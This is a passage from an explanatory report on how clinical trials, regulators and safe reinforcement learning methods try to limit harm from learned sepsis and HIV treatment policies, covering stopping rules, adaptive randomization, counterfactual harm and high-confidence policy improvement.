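In many large trials, an independent board examines the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it, as the board of the SMART interruption trial did. Not every trial has had such a board. *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 1,772 randomized trials published in leading journals before 2005, of which only 576 reported a monitoring committee or an interim analysis.

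If a board stops a trial the first time a difference is statistically significant, repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. When two treatments are equally good and the board tests the results five times at the usual 5% level, that chance is about 14%. Trials therefore set stopping boundaries in advance that require stronger evidence at early checks.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is a common choice. With one look halfway through and another at the end, it requires a p-value below 0.0052 at the first look and below 0.048 at the second. In the example with death rates of 25% and 20%, the board would first look after 545 patients in each group. With 136 deaths in one group, the trial would cross the boundary only if the other group had 98 or fewer.

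The expected numbers of deaths at that point are 136 and 109, so the trial has only about a one in five chance of stopping then, even though the difference between the treatments is real. If it does stop, another 545 patients avoid the worse treatment, which prevents about 27 deaths. Some trials require less evidence to stop because a new treatment seems harmful than to stop because it seems beneficial.

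Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, argue that stopping rules written in advance let researchers decide how much evidence would make further harm to participants avoidable. They acknowledge that stopping early can bias the estimated effect or make it less precise.

A system that keeps learning would complicate the board's job, because by the time the board reviews 90-day deaths, the policy that treated those patients may no longer be in use. The trial could keep each version of the policy fixed until enough results have come in, but then the system would learn more slowly.

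### Changing the odds during a trial

Response-adaptive randomization uses earlier patients' results to adjust later patients' chances of receiving each treatment. Thompson sampling was the first such method. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes Thompson's hope of saving "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

An early use of adaptive randomization damaged its reputation. In the 1980s researchers tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, in critically ill newborns. They chose each baby's treatment as if drawing a coloured ball from an urn, and added balls for whichever treatment seemed to work. The eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died. Many doctors found the result unconvincing because the comparison group had only one baby, and researchers ran a second trial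 with fixed randomization. Robertson and colleagues report that adaptive randomization was rare in clinical trials for about the next 20 years.

A later leukaemia trial started by giving patients an equal chance of receiving each of three treatments. To protect the comparison group, it kept the chance of receiving the standard treatment at one third while all three remained in the trial. After 24 patients, the chance of receiving one of the experimental treatments had fallen to about 7%, so the researchers closed that arm, according to *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*. This spared later patients a treatment that looked poor, but the decision was based on very few people.

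REMAP-CAP uses the approach on a much larger scale, in patients with severe pneumonia, a common cause of sepsis. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that the trial has enrolled more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals since 2016. The trial groups treatments into domains, such as antivirals and corticosteroids. A patient can join several domains and is randomized separately in each. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis* explains that doctors in some hospitals can choose randomization while entering treatment orders.

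As results come in, REMAP-CAP's statistical model updates the probability that each treatment is best, and later patients can have a higher chance of receiving the more promising ones. This resembles online reinforcement learning, but the treatments are ones that researchers have chosen in advance. The trial's randomization also doesn't adjust a patient's dose every few hours, as the AI Clinician would. RECOVERY, another large trial of COVID-19 treatments, kept its randomization probabilities fixed, according to *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*

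### The dispute over adaptive randomization

Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. The table includes a tempered version of Thompson sampling, which keeps the chances of assigning each treatment closer to equal, especially early on. A "wrong-way imbalance" means the worse treatment got more patients than the better one, by over 10% of the trial's size.

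| Method | Expected successes, 200 patients | Wrong-way imbalance, 200 patients | Expected successes, 654 patients | Wrong-way imbalance, 654 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Tempered version | 63 | 3.8% | 210 | 1.0% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

Thompson sampling helps patients on average but doubles the risk of an imbalance toward the worse treatment in the smaller trial. With 654 patients, it achieves most of the possible benefit, though in a few trials it keeps favoring the worse treatment. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) proposes another way to temper Thompson sampling, by giving some weight to the possibility that the treatments are equally good.

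Critics also worry about changes over time. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good. The first 100 patients are split evenly between them, and 70% survive on each. B happens to look better early on, so 80 of the next 100 patients receive it. Care has improved by then, and 80% survive on either treatment. Overall, 76% of patients survive on B and 73% on A, only because a larger share of B's patients came later. Comparing patients only within the same period removes this false difference but can require a larger trial.

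Some critics reject the method altogether. Robertson and colleagues quote one statistician's advice to "Just Say No". Another, Begg, calls it "explicitly unethical", arguing that a trial is no longer in equipoise once it favours one treatment. Baas and colleagues reply that equipoise has never required opinion to be evenly split. If 40% of experts would give a treatment to their own patients, they argue, it can't be wrong to give a participant some chance of receiving it.

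Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, objects that changing patients' odds of getting each treatment is only a partial remedy. If the early results are strong enough to make equal chances unfair, it is hard to see why any patient should still get the treatment that seems worse. Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, argues that equipoise should lead researchers to learn as much as possible from each patient they enrol. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* expresses doubt that equipoise is still as useful for trials that keep changing.

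Adaptive randomization can reduce treatment failures without slowing learning. Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, compared methods with 80% power to detect the difference between treatments with success rates of 20% and 35%. Equal randomization needed 219 patients, and treatment failed for 159 of them. A method designed to balance power against patients' benefit needed 210 patients, and treatment failed for 150.

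The best trial design depends partly on how many people will benefit from the answer. In a rare disease, a large share of all patients may be in the trial, so treating them well matters as much as learning for the future. Nearly all sepsis patients are outside any trial, so the better design is the one that gives a reliable answer soonest. Adaptive randomization is easier to justify when a trial compares many treatments and can drop the poor ones, or when results arrive quickly.

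### Randomizing patients more than once

Most of these trials compare single treatments or whole strategies. A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial can test the separate decisions within a treatment policy. Its acronym is also SMART, but the SMART interruption trial randomized people only once and did not use this design.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 800 sepsis patients to less or more fluid. Six hours later, half of each group is still in shock, and the researchers randomly assign those patients again, to vasopressin or a higher dose of norepinephrine. The trial therefore tests four policies, such as "less fluid, then vasopressin if shock continues".

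In the group that received less fluid, 200 patients came out of shock and 10% of them died. Of the 100 who stayed in shock and received vasopressin, 30% died. Simply pooling these 300 patients gives a death rate of 16.7%, which is too low because only half of the patients still in shock received vasopressin. The patients who came out of shock had a one in two chance of treatment that fitted the policy, so each gets a weight of 2. The others had a one in four chance and get a weight of 4:

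$$\frac{200\times2\times0.1+100\times4\times0.3}{200\times2+100\times4}=20\%$$

This is weighted importance sampling. It works much better here than on old records because the researchers set the treatment probabilities themselves, so unrecorded reasons for treatment can't bias them. The effective sample size is 267 out of 300. But a policy that chose among 25 dose combinations every four hours would have far too many possible treatment sequences to test this way, so researchers would have to pick a few important decisions to test.

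### Software that changes after approval

A trial tests one version of a policy. If the software later retrains on new patients, its recommendations may change, and regulators have to decide whether it needs another review.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes to a product along with the product itself. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

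This arrangement suits occasional updates that the manufacturer tests before release. It is harder to apply to a policy that changes after every patient, because nobody would have time to check each version. It also depends on a good test. Policies with similar estimated values can recommend different doses, so an update could pass a test based on old records and still treat patients very differently from the previous version.

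In January 2026 guidance, the FDA also relaxed its approach to some software that advises doctors. Software that recommends a single treatment can avoid device review if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*. A sepsis dosing system may not qualify, because experts disagree about the right dose.

In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible evidence, from tests on old records and silent use in hospitals to randomized trials. The discussion paper suggests more scrutiny for devices that act on their own and those whose errors could do serious harm. It sets no requirements, and it had drawn more than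 500 comments by November, as RAPS's *GenAI* reports.

In the European Union, most medical AI has to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that the AI Act allows a learning system to change in ways the manufacturer specified at the first assessment. The device rules have no such exemption, and manufacturers must tell the independent body that certified the product about any change that may affect safety or performance.

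Joint EU guidance from June 2025 recommends accepting changes under both laws if they were planned and assessed in advance. The guidance is not legally binding, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expects some certifying bodies to be stricter because they could be liable for missing a dangerous change. The EU has not yet explained in detail what a plan for changes must contain.

The EU has also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Until then, the medical device rules still cover these products. Taylor Wessing notes that lawmakers rejected a proposal that would have stopped the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to medical devices.

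Even with permission to update its software, a manufacturer would generally need approval for a clinical study before its system could try uncertain doses on patients to learn from them. The study would require the usual ethical review and consent.

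## Why is safety so hard to guarantee for each patient?

Monitoring boards and stopping rules limit how many people a trial harms, but they cannot guarantee that the treatment will be safe for any particular participant. Per-patient safety is a stronger requirement because it limits the harm to each person treated, not only the average harm. Some obstacles to it would remain even with flawless records and unlimited computing power.

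### What a limit on average harm allows

Suppose a hospital will use a new policy only if it seriously harms no more than 5% of patients. A policy that exposes every patient to a 5% risk meets this limit, but so does one that exposes 90 of every 100 patients to no risk and the other 10 to a 50% risk. If those 10 are the patients with kidney failure, the second policy would be expected to seriously harm half of them while still meeting the limit.

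Safe reinforcement learning often gives each step a cost as well as a reward. For example, the cost might be 1 for every block in which a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low. A designer can limit $C$, the total cost over one patient's stay, in several ways.

| Kind of limit | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$ | The average total cost is at most $d$ |
| Probabilistic | $P_\pi(C > \eta) \le \epsilon$ | At most a share $\epsilon$ of patients have a total cost above $\eta$ |
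| Every patient | $P_\pi(C \le \xi) = 1$ | No patient's total cost exceeds $\xi$ |

The conventional safety limit applies to the average, which allows large differences between patients. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a simple task. At each step a system can either stop or continue, which earns one point and causes one unit of damage. If damage may average up to 5 units, the best policy is to continue with a probability of 5/6 at each step. About a third of runs then cause more than 5 units of damage, and 13% cause more than 10. If no run may exceed 5 units, the best policy is to continue exactly five times and then stop. This always causes 5 units of damage and earns 5 points, the same as the first policy's average.

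A probabilistic limit restricts how many patients can have a very bad outcome, but it allows the risk to fall on one group. The policy that endangers patients with kidney failure harms 5 people in 100, so it also meets a probabilistic limit of 5%.

A strict enough limit on the average number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of having any. The method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) amounts to requiring that the average number of unsafe steps per run be no more than $\delta$. The chance that a run has any unsafe step is then also at most $\delta$, because each such run adds at least one unsafe step to the total. But a policy can meet the limit on probability and still fail the limit on the average. If 1% of patients spent all 13 blocks of their stay in danger and the rest spent none, the average would be 0.13 unsafe blocks per patient. The policy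 would fail an average limit of 0.05, although it keeps 99% of patients out of danger.

The phrase "with high probability" in a safety theorem can also mislead. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it refers to the chance that all the policies the system tries during learning meet the limit on average cost. A 95% guarantee of this type therefore does not mean that 95% of patients will be safe.

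*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula for the strictest limit, which must hold for every patient. No sepsis policy could meet such a limit if it ruled out death, because some patients die whatever their doctors do. This kind of limit suits quantities that the system controls directly. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out, and a cap on a patient's total fluid would work in much the same way. A designer can also cap each dose. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with limits that must hold at every step, even during training, and mentions healthcare as one use. But a dose below the cap can still be wrong for a particular patient.

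A more realistic goal is to apply the probabilistic limit separately to each kind of patient. If $X$ stands for everything doctors have measured about a patient, the requirement is

$$P_\pi(C > \eta \mid X = x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x$$

This rules out the policy that endangers people with kidney failure, as long as $X$ includes kidney function. It does not protect a group defined by a trait that nobody has thought to measure.

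### One patient, one outcome

Patients may understand "do no harm" differently, as a promise that the new treatment will not leave them worse off than the old one would have. Breaking this promise is called counterfactual harm. Nobody can observe it directly, because no patient goes through the same illness under both treatments.

In the earlier example of a trial, 25% of patients die on the old treatment and 20% on the new one. Each patient belongs to one of four types, depending on what would happen under each treatment. The two death rates and $h$, the share who would die only under the new treatment, together determine the other three shares.

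| What would happen to the patient | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Survives on either treatment | 75% − $h$ |
| Dies only on the old treatment | 5% + $h$ |
| Dies only on the new treatment | $h$ |
| Dies on either treatment | 20% − $h$ |

None of these shares can be negative, so $h$ can be anything from 0 to 20%. At one extreme, the new treatment saves 5 patients in every 100 and kills nobody, and at the other, it saves 25 and kills 20. Both produce the same trial results. A larger trial would measure the 25% and 20% death rates more precisely, but it would not narrow the range for $h$.

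Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that these bounds are the tightest possible and extended them to patients with different characteristics. If $d_0(x)$ and $d_1(x)$ are the death rates under the old and new treatments for patients with characteristics $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{d_1(X)-d_0(X),\,0\}\right] \;\le\; h \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{d_1(X),\,1-d_0(X)\}\right]$$

The lower bound includes only groups in which the new treatment has the higher death rate. The upper bound holds because the new treatment cannot kill more people than die on it, or more than would have survived on the old one.

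Suppose the same trial also recorded how ill the patients were.

| Group | Share of patients | Deaths on old treatment | Deaths on new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 20% | 85% | 50% |
| Less ill | 80% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 25% | 20% |

The new treatment raises the death rate among less ill patients by 2.5 points, so it kills at least 2% of all patients (0.8 × 2.5%). Among very ill patients, only 15% would have survived on the old treatment, so the new one can kill at most 15% of them. The upper bound for all patients is (0.2 × 15%) + (0.8 × 12.5%) = 13%. One extra measurement narrows the range from 0–20% to 2–13%.

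It also suggests a better policy of giving the new treatment only to very ill patients. Overall mortality would fall to 18%, and at most 3% of patients, possibly none, would die because of the change. Kallus shows that when a policy gives every group the treatment with the better average result, the data are always consistent with nobody being harmed, but they can almost never confirm it.

The exceptions are cases where the outcome is certain. If everyone with a disease dies without treatment, treatment cannot kill anyone who would otherwise have survived. Kallus proved that data can reveal the exact share of patients harmed only if, for nearly every kind of patient whose treatment would change, the result of at least one of the treatments is certain. Sepsis and HIV outcomes are rarely that predictable.

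### Two worlds with the same records

The bounds assume that doctors have used both treatments. If nobody has tried a treatment, even its average effect is unknown.

Imagine a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses that no doctor has given to a certain kind of sepsis patient. In world A, 10% of these patients would die on it, and in world B, 60% would. Every combination that doctors have used has a death rate of 20% in both worlds. The records are therefore equally likely in either world, and by Bayes' rule they do not change the odds:

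$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{records})}{P(B \mid \text{records})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Records from a million more patients treated in the usual ways would not change the odds of being in world A rather than world B. Until the first patient receives the new combination, a learning system cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it must behave the same way in both. Trying the combination triples that patient's risk of death in world B, while never trying it in world A means missing a treatment that would halve the number of deaths. No algorithm can both find the better treatment in A and avoid the danger in B without knowledge from outside the records.

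That knowledge might come from pharmacology, animal experiments or the effects of similar doses. Suppose researchers know that raising a dose by one level can increase mortality by at most two percentage points. If 20% of patients die at the level below, at most 22% would die on the new dose, so world B is impossible. The safety guarantee then depends entirely on the two-point figure, and the hospital could not tell from the records if that figure were wrong.

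The system could also ask a person for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a system that can consult a mentor as it tries to avoid catastrophes, meaning irreparable mistakes. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each decision. Even with a 99.9% chance at each one, it would get through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe only about 37% of the time. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

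The problem is easier if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. For that case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that asks for help less and less often and eventually performs about as well as the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a system mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help in unfamiliar situations. This requires that advice about one situation also apply to similar ones, which the paper calls local generalization.

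A doctor could act as the mentor in a hospital, but no doctor knows the effect of a combination of treatments that nobody has used. These guarantees also describe performance over a long period, so they offer little protection to the first patients.

### Mistakes that no later decision can undo

Most learning algorithms have a guarantee about regret, the total reward the learner misses compared with the best policy. A good algorithm's average regret per step shrinks towards zero as it learns. This guarantee assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes.

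*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines recoverability precisely. Let $g^*(s)$ be the best long-run average reward that any policy could earn starting from state $s$. The process is recoverable if this is the same for every state:

$$\max_s g^*(s) - \min_{s'} g^*(s') = 0$$

An irreversible change is acceptable under this definition if the patient can do just as well afterwards. HIV drug resistance usually does not meet this condition. Suppose the best available treatment scores 10 points a month before the virus becomes resistant and 7 points afterwards. If one bad choice of drugs causes resistance, the patient loses 3 points every month for life, and nothing the system learns later will bring the average regret back to zero.

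A hospital's learning system, though, starts again with each new patient, so the process is recoverable when measured across patients, and the usual guarantees can apply. If the system harms the first 50 patients, who do not recover, and treats the next 10,000 well, its average regret is still tiny. An algorithm can therefore have an excellent mathematical guarantee that gives its early patients almost no protection.

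Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed letting a system explore only where it could probably get back. Their examples include a robot helicopter that learns to fly. It may try new manoeuvres only if it would still have a good chance of landing safely when someone ended the experiment. Formally, an exploring policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level $\delta$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

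$$P_\beta\left(\text{return to } s_0 \text{ by following } \pi_r \text{ from } S_T\right) \ge \delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, $S_T$ is the state the system has reached by following $\pi_o$ when the experiment stops, and $\beta$ is the system's belief about how its actions affect the world. For HIV, the home state might be one in which standard drugs still suppress the virus.

The return policy has to work even though it is uncertain which of the system's models is correct. Suppose an experimental drug causes a dangerous reaction. One of two antidotes will reverse it, but doctors do not know which, and there is time to give only one. A way back exists in either case, but the patient has only a 50% chance of getting the right antidote. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to show that the existence of a way back does not guarantee safety.

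They also show that averaging over the possibilities can make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose a single antidote either always works or never works, with equal probability. If the system uses the average, it treats each dose as a separate coin toss and calculates that ten doses would almost certainly succeed. But if the first dose fails, the others will too, so the chance of recovery is still 50%.

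Deciding whether any safe exploring policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Policies that meet it are safe at the chosen level, but it may also exclude some safe policies, which would reduce exploration. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, their method explored better than ordinary methods.

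The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prior belief. If designers give world B a probability of one in a thousand, the untried combination of doses will look safe, whichever world the patients are in. The guarantee is also hard to apply to sepsis. Recovery is the natural home state, but about a fifth of patients die under current care, so no policy could provide a 95% chance of returning to it. The guarantee would instead have to be that exploration lowers a patient's chance of recovery by no more than a small amount compared with a baseline policy.

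### When nobody has come to harm yet

Testing a treatment on patients gives direct evidence about its risks, but a clean record proves less than it may seem to. If the true risk of a serious injury is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

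| Patients treated without an injury | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The AI Clinician's first hospital study aimed to include 15 patients. Even if doctors had followed its advice for all of them without injuring anyone, the result would have been consistent with an injury risk of nearly one in five for each patient.

The calculation also gives only an average across the kinds of patients in the study. If 10 of 100 patients have kidney failure and nobody is injured, the upper limit on the injury rate is 3% for the whole group but 26% for patients with kidney failure. Showing that treatment is safe for each kind of patient therefore requires far more evidence than showing that it is safe on average. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states. To show that its recommended dose injures fewer than 1% of patients in each state,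 researchers would need about 300 uses without an injury per state, or 225,000 in total.

Safety is even harder to guarantee in sepsis. The 3/n rule works for injuries that doctors can trace to the treatment, such as a severe allergic reaction. To detect a small rise in deaths, however, researchers need a comparison group and sample sizes like the earlier 1,090 patients per treatment, for each kind of patient and each dose.

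### Penalizing estimated harm

With stronger assumptions, researchers can estimate counterfactual harm and train a policy to avoid it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) starts with an invented example of four patients who each have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only at the first step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

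Their method compares each treatment $a$ with a reference treatment $a'$. The harm rate for patients in state $x$ is the share who would do worse on $a$:

$$\text{HR}(x;a,a') = P\left(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\right)$$

where $Y(a)$ is a patient's immediate outcome on treatment $a$. The method subtracts $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate from the recorded outcome, then runs fitted Q iteration on the adjusted outcomes. A larger penalty $\beta$ makes the policy more cautious.

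To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues have to assume how a patient's outcomes on the two treatments are related. They use a copula, a formula that joins two separate distributions into one. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the average outcome on each treatment, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation $\rho$ describes whether patients who would do well on one treatment would also do well on the other. Records can supply everything in the formula except $\rho$, because no patient has both outcomes.

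The assumption can matter a lot. Suppose outcomes average 6 on a new treatment and 5 on the reference, with a standard deviation of 2 on each.

| Assumed correlation | Estimated share harmed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

Li and colleagues tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients from the Health Gym dataset, each with 60 months of measurements. They sorted the drugs into four groups and used one as the reference. The outcome was a score that Parbhoo and colleagues built from viral load, CD4 count and resistance mutations. The table shows the results assuming a correlation of zero.

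| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' overall drug frequencies | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Random choice | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with a penalty of 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned with a penalty of 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Learned with a penalty of 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

A penalty of 3 cut the estimated harm rate by more than half and lowered the outcome by 12%. Many patients might accept that trade-off if the estimates were right. The comparison with doctors is less informative because that row reflects only how often doctors chose each group of drugs, not which patients they chose it for.

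Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of correlations, and they report results for 0, 0.5 and 1. The penalized policies have similar harm rates at all three, but the policy learned without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 every time. Its estimated harm rate should normally change with the correlation, so these results do not show how much the benefit of the penalty depends on the assumed correlation.

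The definition of harm also has limits. It counts any lower score as harm, so a slightly lower CD4 count is treated the same as losing control of the virus, although Li and colleagues also offer a version that measures the size of the loss. Each comparison covers only the immediate outcome, so the harm rate does not count resistance that appears later. Harm is also measured relative to a reference treatment, so always giving that treatment would produce a harm rate of zero, even if the treatment was poor.

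The method's mathematical guarantee also concerns averages. It bounds how much the learned policy's expected harm can differ from that of the best policy for the chosen penalty. It assumes no unmeasured confounding, and it does not limit the risk to any one patient.

### Should counterfactual harm guide treatment?

Researchers disagree about whether doctors should consider counterfactual harm. Mueller and Pearl argue in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) that they should. If 10% of patients die in a trial both with and without a drug, the drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. A health minister might not care which is true, but a patient who wants the drug for pain relief would.

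They also show that records of patients' own choices can sometimes settle the question. In their main example, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both among those who choose it and among those who don't.

The men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. If all men took the drug, the same 49% would survive, so the men who avoid it would all have died on it. Since 70% of those men survive without it, the drug would kill 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. By the same reasoning, it would save 49%. The trial results for women are almost identical, but women's choices imply that the drug would kill none of them.

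Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that ordinary averages reveal the same danger if researchers use all the same information. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises the rate by the same amount among men who would avoid it. A doctor can therefore ask which treatment a man would choose and follow his preference, without considering what would have happened to him otherwise. They prove that, with the same data, the two approaches always agree on whether there is evidence of harm. They also point out that the example is strange because every man in it would certainly die on the option he did not choose.

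The approaches can still lead to different decisions if a doctor considers causing a death worse than failing to prevent one. In the trial with death rates of 25% and 20%, the new treatment saves $5 + h$ patients in every 100 and kills $h$. If a death it causes counts twice as much as a death it prevents, the new treatment is preferable only when $5 + h > 2h$, which means $h$ is below 5. Otherwise the doctor keeps the old treatment, and five more patients in every 100 die. The doctor cannot tell from the trial whether $h$ is below 5.

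In their earlier article, *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that when policy-makers optimize this kind of measure, "in general, more people will die". They suggest defining harm as giving a patient a treatment with a worse expected result, given everything known about that patient. Trials can test for harm in this sense, and the definition fits medical practice, where a doctor who chooses an accepted treatment has met the standard of care even if the patient would have done better on another.

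Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Giving each patient the treatment with the better survival rate among similar patients saves more lives than any rule that decides differently.

Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate the objection in *Russian roulette* (2024). A player must choose between a gun with one bullet in six chambers and a safer gun with one bullet in seven. If the guns are independent, switching to the safer gun has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would have survived with the first. If saving a life counts half as much as causing a death, the switch scores $0.5 \times 6/42 - 5/42 = -1/21$, so the rule favors the more dangerous gun. *The Application Matters* (2026) continues the argument with modern medical oaths, which include duties that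 arise from medicine's role in society and its use of scientific methods.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the approach in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They apply the numbers from the roulette example to a judge deciding whether to require bail. Requiring it prevents new arrests among 14% of defendants but causes them among 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes. They also prove that such preferences are logically consistent if a person ranks complete sets of possible outcomes, including those that do not happen.

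The preference is consistent but may still be wrong for medicine, where avoiding one kind of death may lead to more deaths overall. A patient might accept that trade-off, but a hospital would need a good reason to impose it on everyone. There is also a practical barrier, because data cannot determine the expected value of the rule that counts caused deaths double. Koch and colleagues explain that data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual measure only if the measure is additive, meaning that it depends on the results of each treatment separately, and this rule is not additive.

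Ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can also produce a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example with three options for tuberculosis.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 recover with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover without side effects, 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics |

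At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Koch and colleagues accept that comparing options in pairs can produce cycles like this one, but their proof of consistency applies to preferences over all possible outcomes together.

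A hospital that keeps updating a learned policy could run into the same problem. Each version might help at least as many patients as it harms compared with the previous one, yet the latest might leave most patients worse off than the original would have. Comparing each update with the original policy as well as the previous version would guard against this.

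## How far does staying close to doctors' practice limit harm?

A learned policy is most dangerous where it departs from current treatment with little evidence. Several offline methods therefore start from a baseline policy, one already in use and accepted as safe enough, and restrict how the computer may change it. For sepsis, the baseline is usually the policy doctors followed in the patient records.

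### A test for the whole policy

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, adopt a new policy only if it passes a statistical test:

1. Set aside four fifths of the records for the test.
2. Use the other fifth to find one candidate policy that seems likely to pass.
3. Estimate the candidate's value on the test records by importance sampling, and calculate a lower confidence limit.
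4. Adopt the candidate if the limit is at least as high as the baseline's value. Otherwise, report "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

At 95% confidence, the chance of adopting a policy worse than the baseline is at most 5%. The method tests only one candidate because testing two could double that chance.

Suppose 80% of patients survive under the baseline and an estimated 84% would survive under the candidate. If $n$ patients carry the estimate and all count equally, the lower limit is about

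$$0.84 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{n}}$$

This is 72% for 25 patients, 78% for 100 and 81% for 400, so the candidate needs about 230 patients to pass. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data had only 25 patients whose treatment matched the learned policy throughout. With that few, the test would nearly always keep the baseline, which is safe but doesn't improve treatment.

The number of records needed also depends on how the researchers calculate the limit. Thomas and colleagues tried three formulas, in tests that involved no patients. With one that makes no assumption about the shape of the data, they approved a better policy in a simulated driving task after 900 runs. With a bootstrap formula, which repeatedly resamples the data, they could do so after as few as 50, but its 5% error rate is only approximate.

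The guarantee assumes that future patients will respond as past ones did, and that the records give the probability of each treatment. Hospitals have to estimate those probabilities, and confounding can make the estimates wrong. Gaps in the records weaken the guarantee less. If a candidate policy relies on treatments that doctors never gave, importance sampling underestimates its value, so the policy is more likely to be rejected.

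The guarantee limits average harm, so it does not protect every group of patients. The 5% limit also applies to only one round of testing. In a 2017 correction, Thomas (*Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*) states that the chance of at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds can be as high as $k$ times the limit for one round. A hospital that updated its policy every month could therefore face a risk of up to 60% over a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, it would have to limit the risk from each update to about 0.4%.

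### Copying doctors where records are few

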